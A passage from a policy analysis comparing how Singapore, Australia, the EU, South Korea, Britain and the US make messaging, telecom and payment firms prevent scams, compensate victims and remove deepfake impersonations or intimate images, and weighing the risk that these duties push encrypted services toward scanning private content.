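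The police wrote the codes in a "technologically neutral manner", so that they apply whether or not a scam uses AI, as the minister told parliament (Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). Most of the requirements concern accounts. A service must:

- get a user's consent before an unknown account can add them to a group
- show the age and country of an account that is not in the user's contacts
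- let users silence, filter or block messages and calls from strangers, and warn them about suspicious accounts
- stop users from adopting names and logos on a police list, including lookalike spellings
- act on users' reports of scams within 24 hours.

A company can do all this without reading a message.

Another requirement goes much further. Services must "proactively detect and promptly remove, or prevent the publication of" images, video or audio that impersonate a public figure, or a brand or business with a verified account. This avoids some of the problems of a duty to detect synthetic media, since it would allow a minister's own avatar and prohibit a human mimic. But a person or a program would still have to examine the images or audio. Several of the seven services encrypt private chats end to end, and the code does not mention encryption. The companies could argue that the word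 "publication" limits the rule to channels and other public features, or that scanning private chats goes beyond the "reasonable steps" the code requires. However, the code's definition of a messaging service includes one-to-one communication, which suggests that the rule covers private chats too.

The police can also issue directives to individual companies. In November 2025 they ordered Apple and Google to block or filter accounts on iMessage and Google Messages that posed as government agencies, and to display a stranger's phone number more prominently than the name the stranger had chosen. *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (Ministry of Home Affairs, Singapore, 2025) explains that people could easily mistake these accounts' messages for official texts because they appear beside ordinary SMS. An equivalent rule on Signal would have drawn attention away from the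 display name chosen by Marco Rubio's impostor.

### The first results

Singapore's scam figures are encouraging, but it is hard to credit the rules for them. Reported cases fell by 14.4% to 16,821 in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier, and losses fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The new code came after this period, but an earlier one had applied to WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat since 2024. Cases across all the designated services, which include social media, fell by 14.1%, about the same as scams overall.

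Cases that began on a messaging platform fell by only 2.0%, to 4,636, while those that began with a phone call fell by 49.1%, to 1,631. Part of the fall in phone call cases may come from a drop in scams where the caller pretends to be a friend, from 1,052 cases to 353. Singapore had also limited each customer to ten postpaid SIM cards, and its banks had begun confirming genuine calls through their apps. The police brief does not separate the effects of these measures.

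Fraudsters also seem to have moved to other services. WhatsApp cases fell by 6.6%, Telegram cases by 2.1% and WeChat cases by 33%. Messaging cases overall fell by less than any of these, so cases on other messaging services probably rose. The police describe continuing phishing messages on iMessage, which had no code until August. Scammers also adapted on Facebook. After the police ordered Meta in September 2025 to act against scams that impersonated certain officials, such scams decreased, but scammers switched to impersonating people the order did not cover. A second order in January 2026 required Meta to improve its facial recognition, according to the *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs.

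In 391 cases in the first half of 2026, the scammer had taken over somebody's WhatsApp account and asked that person's contacts for money. The name, number and account age would all have been the real owner's. The code requires the owner to approve any login from a new device, which should do more to prevent these scams than either a label or a voice detector.

### Who pays the victim?

Fines under Singapore's code go to the state. Compensation comes from a separate scheme, the Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024 and covers phishing. The bank pays if it breached its listed duties. Otherwise, the mobile operator pays if it breached its own, such as filtering texts for scams. If both met their duties, the victim gets nothing, according to Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA. The scheme does not require messaging apps to pay. It also excludes payments that victims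 made themselves, which accounted for 80.8% of reported scams in the first half of 2026. It would not have covered a finance director who followed instructions given in a cloned voice.

In September 2026, members of parliament asked whether victims should be able to sue a service that broke the rules or receive a share of its fines. Goh replied that the questions fell outside the bill. He also cited objections to a recovery fund, including the risk that people who expect compensation will take less care.

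Australia comes closest to making messaging companies accountable to victims. Its Scams Prevention Framework, passed in 2025, covers banks, phone companies and some digital platforms. The Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026) includes instant messaging services. From 31 March 2027, these services must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, report them, and respond to victims. Penalties can reach A$50 million, according to the Australian Treasury (2025).

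A victim can recover money from a business that failed in its duties. The victim must first complain to the business and can then go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free dispute service, or to court. *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page by ASIC, one of the country's financial regulators, says the same authority will hear complaints against all three sectors. That suits frauds that begin in an app and end at a bank. But the framework protects individuals and small businesses, so a company the size of Arup could not use it.

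The Australian government had not finished the detailed codes when it closed its consultation in June 2026. The Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) describes draft tests based on the number of Australian users and on global revenue of more than $1 billion. If a service must meet both tests, Signal will not be covered, because it is a nonprofit that spends a small fraction of that sum. There are no results yet because most of the duties have not begun.

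In November 2025 the EU's Parliament and governments agreed new payment rules. A bank or other payment firm must cover a customer's loss if it lacked proper fraud prevention, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. It must also refund a customer tricked by criminals posing as its staff, if the customer reports the fraud to the police and the firm. An online platform that was told about fraudulent content and left it up must then repay the firm.

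The platform's liability therefore depends on notice, and probably on the content being public. Meta could be liable for a scam in a WhatsApp channel, but probably not for the same scam in a private chat. The new rules also apply "in some cases" to electronic communications providers, but the liability Repasi described concerns platforms. Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed text on 5 May 2026, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026). Companies will have a transition period after formal adoption, so the effects of these rules can't be measured yet either.

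In South Korea, the question is whether phone companies should compensate voice phishing victims alongside banks. Under existing law, banks have mainly been liable when a fraudster makes an unauthorized payment, but many victims make the payment themselves. By October 2025, the five largest banks had compensated only 10% of reported cases (Choi, 2025, *Top lenders cover only 10% of voice phishing losses*). In July 2026, the financial regulator gave lawmakers a plan that would require banks to reimburse victims unless the banks can prove that a statutory exemption applies. *Banks face full liability for voice phishing compensation* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes the plan as a blueprint, not yet a law.

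The plan before lawmakers would make only the banks pay. The banks want phone companies and the government to share the cost, and warn that guaranteed refunds would encourage false claims and collusion with criminals, according to The Korea Times (2026). Their case for including phone companies is reasonable, because those companies already run voice-phishing detectors and can cut off a number. Since 4 August 2026, revised rules have also made it easier for banks, phone companies and investigators to share data on such fraud, according to *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data* (2026), from South Korea's Financial Services Commission.

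Britain has had compulsory reimbursement for longer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund individuals, very small businesses and small charities who were tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, and they can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost in eligible cases in the first three months. The scheme shows that refunds can work without anyone examining a call, but the app or phone company the scammer used contributes nothing to the refund.

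| Place | Who compensates the victim | Condition | What a phone or messaging company may owe | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Bank, then mobile operator | Phishing only, after a breach of listed duties | Operators can owe the loss; apps owe nothing | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | Any covered business at fault | The business failed in its duties | Both can owe compensation | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
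| EU | Payment firm | Poor fraud prevention, or criminals posed as the firm's staff | Platforms repay the firm if they ignored a notice; private chats probably outside | Agreed but not yet applied |
| South Korea | Bank | Any voice phishing, unless an exemption applies | Nothing under the plan | Proposed in July |
| Britain | Sending and receiving payment firms, half each | The victim was tricked into paying within the UK | Nothing | In force since October 2024 |

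### Artificial voices on American phone lines

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts phone calls that use cloned voices. It prohibits calling mobile phones with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented or there is an emergency. Its rules for home lines are similar but looser. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices, including clones of real people, count as artificial under the act. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

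The ruling added little to the law against fraudsters, who were already breaking other laws, and it gave phone companies no new duty. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number rather than for using an AI-generated voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. That month, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act. A judge could therefore decide independently whether a criminal who speaks live through voice-changing software is using an artificial voice.

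The FCC went further in August 2024 and proposed requiring callers who use AI to disclose it, both when they ask for consent and at the start of each call. The proposal would have exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls. The same notice asked for comment on software that detects AI-generated calls and warns the person who answers, and on whether its users needed new privacy rules. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented from that part because he objected to third parties monitoring phone calls in the name of safety. Neither the proposal nor the questions about detection appear to have led to a rule. The FCC's later robocall notices focus on who is calling and whether phone companies' signatures can be trusted.

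### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became American law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. Since 19 May 2026, companies must also offer people a way to report such images, and must remove the image and any "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the Act, and a company that fails to comply may have to pay up to $53,088 per violation.

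The person pictured, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, give enough information to find the image, and state in good faith that the person pictured did not consent to its publication. The company doesn't have to work out whether AI made the picture, because the same right covers realistic fake nudes and real photographs.

It is much less clear whether she can use that right against a private chat. The Act covers services that are open to the public and primarily provide a forum for users' content, "including messages". It excludes email and broadband providers but not messaging apps, and it has no exception for encryption, which suggests that Congress meant to include apps such as WhatsApp. But the removal duty applies only to images "published" on the platform, and a court might decide that sending a picture to one person does not publish it. A group chat with 200 members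 would be harder to exclude. The Act does not seem to cover ordinary texting and phone calls, since neither is primarily a forum for users' content.

If the rule does apply to a WhatsApp group and one of the girl's friends in the group reports the picture, the company can suspend the sender and delete the encrypted file from its servers, so that anyone who has not yet downloaded it no longer can. The company cannot search other chats for copies, and it can remove the picture from classmates' phones only if its app lets it delete messages remotely.

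The phrase "known identical copies" helps the company, because it doesn't have to remove copies it doesn't know about. But EFF warned before the Act passed that companies might give up encryption to be sure of complying. That seems unlikely for WhatsApp, because privacy is a large part of its appeal, but a smaller service might well decide that encrypting its chats wasn't worth the legal risk. The FTC can enforce the Act against nonprofits too, so being a nonprofit would not protect Signal.

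A more immediate danger is that companies will remove lawful images. The Act protects companies that remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. Because a company has 48 hours to decide and faces a large penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, it has a strong incentive to remove whatever people report. In a private chat, an innocent person could lose their account as a result.

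Early enforcement has mostly avoided these questions. In May 2026 the FTC sent reminders to companies including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then warned 12 companies offering AI image tools that they seemed to lack a proper way for people to request removal, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement*. Such letters are not formal findings, according to the FTC's template for them. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to report a company that had missed the deadline. No penalty under the removal duty seems to have become public by early December.

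### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers most services on which users can send each other content, including private and encrypted messaging. Companies must assess the risk that criminals will use their service and take proportionate steps to reduce it. The priority offences include fraud by false representation and sharing intimate images without consent, which under British law covers an image that only "appears to show" the person. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

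The Act excludes email, SMS and live one-to-one voice calls. It therefore doesn't cover a one-to-one WhatsApp call using a cloned voice, but it does cover a recorded message in the same voice or a deepfake on a video call. The exclusion protects ordinary conversation from regulation, but it also leaves out calls like the one the fake lawyer made to the Fideuram chairman.

Ofcom writes codes that describe how companies can comply, but the Act does not let it use them to recommend software that analyses private content. A messaging company must still consider fraud in private chats, but Ofcom's advice there has to rely on other measures, such as reporting tools and action against accounts. Ofcom lists end-to-end encryption among the features that can raise the risk of crime on a service. This gives companies a reason to do more about accounts and reports, but it is not an instruction to remove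 encryption.

Ofcom's separate power to require approved detection technology in private messages covers only child sexual abuse material, including realistic AI-generated images of it. Before using this power, Ofcom would need a report from an independent expert and would have to weigh the effect on privacy. The government would also have to approve minimum accuracy standards, on which Ofcom began consulting in December 2024. Ofcom can instead order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop suitable technology. Ministers had made technical feasibility a condition for scanning encrypted messages, and such an order could require a company to help make scanning feasible. Ofcom does not appear to have used either power against an encrypted service.

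The power does not cover fraud or intimate images of adults. Ofcom's latest fraud proposals are about advertising. *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* (Anadolu, 1 December 2026) reports that the government supports the proposals, which would make it harder for scammers to open advertising accounts and strengthen checks on advertisers who promote financial services.

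### Scanning under another name

These laws avoid many of the problems with labels and detectors because they target harm. Most of the documented frauds combined several kinds of deception, so a rule about impersonation covers more of each fraud than a rule about synthetic media would.

The danger is that a company will examine everything to protect itself, and the strength of that temptation depends on what makes the company liable. A company that has to display how old a stranger's account is knows when it has done enough, but one that has to prevent impersonation doesn't, because each case it misses is evidence against it. Singapore's new penalties add to the pressure. *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (Sun, 2026) reports that the bill parliament passed on 9 September 2026 raises the maximum penalty from S$1 million to S$10 million. Goh said that each failure to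 achieve a required outcome may count as a separate breach.

The code sets no penalty for blocking a genuine message. It requires companies to report each year on how well their measures work, but its examples are accounts and content removed and reports handled, not mistakes. A company that thought only about penalties would switch on a filter that stopped one more impersonation a year and wrongly blocked 1,000 genuine messages. In an encrypted app, the filter would have to run on users' phones, and most of the objections to client-side scanning would apply if it blocked messages or reported them to the company.

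Singapore's compensation scheme already puts a duty of this kind on phone companies. It requires them to run an "anti-scam filter over all SMS", which they can do because they can read text messages. The filter looks for malicious links, a much narrower task than judging whether a voice is fake. Still, it shows that a law on compensation for losses can require a company to check everyone's messages without being framed as surveillance.

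Laws that depend on a report create less of this pressure. Under the EU's payment rules, a platform is liable only for content that someone has reported to it, and under the TAKE IT DOWN Act the 48 hours start with a request. But these laws don't protect the first victim, and a live call leaves nothing to remove. Australia's draft codes offer a different safeguard. Following them would be the main factor in deciding whether a company took reasonable steps, according to Bright Law's *Scams Prevention Framework draft Codes*, so a company that carried out the listed measures would have little reason to do more scanning. That helps only if the final measures don't involve private content, and the Treasury was still consulting on whether the drafts struck the right balance with privacy.

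Among these laws, Britain's protects private content most clearly, because it bars codes from recommending that services analyse it. But a legislature can write an exception into the same Act, as Britain did with its separate power over child abuse material. Singapore could remove most of the doubt by stating that its code never requires a service to examine end-to-end encrypted content. Without that statement, WhatsApp and Apple have to guess whether "all reasonable steps" includes checking the pictures and voices on their users' phones.
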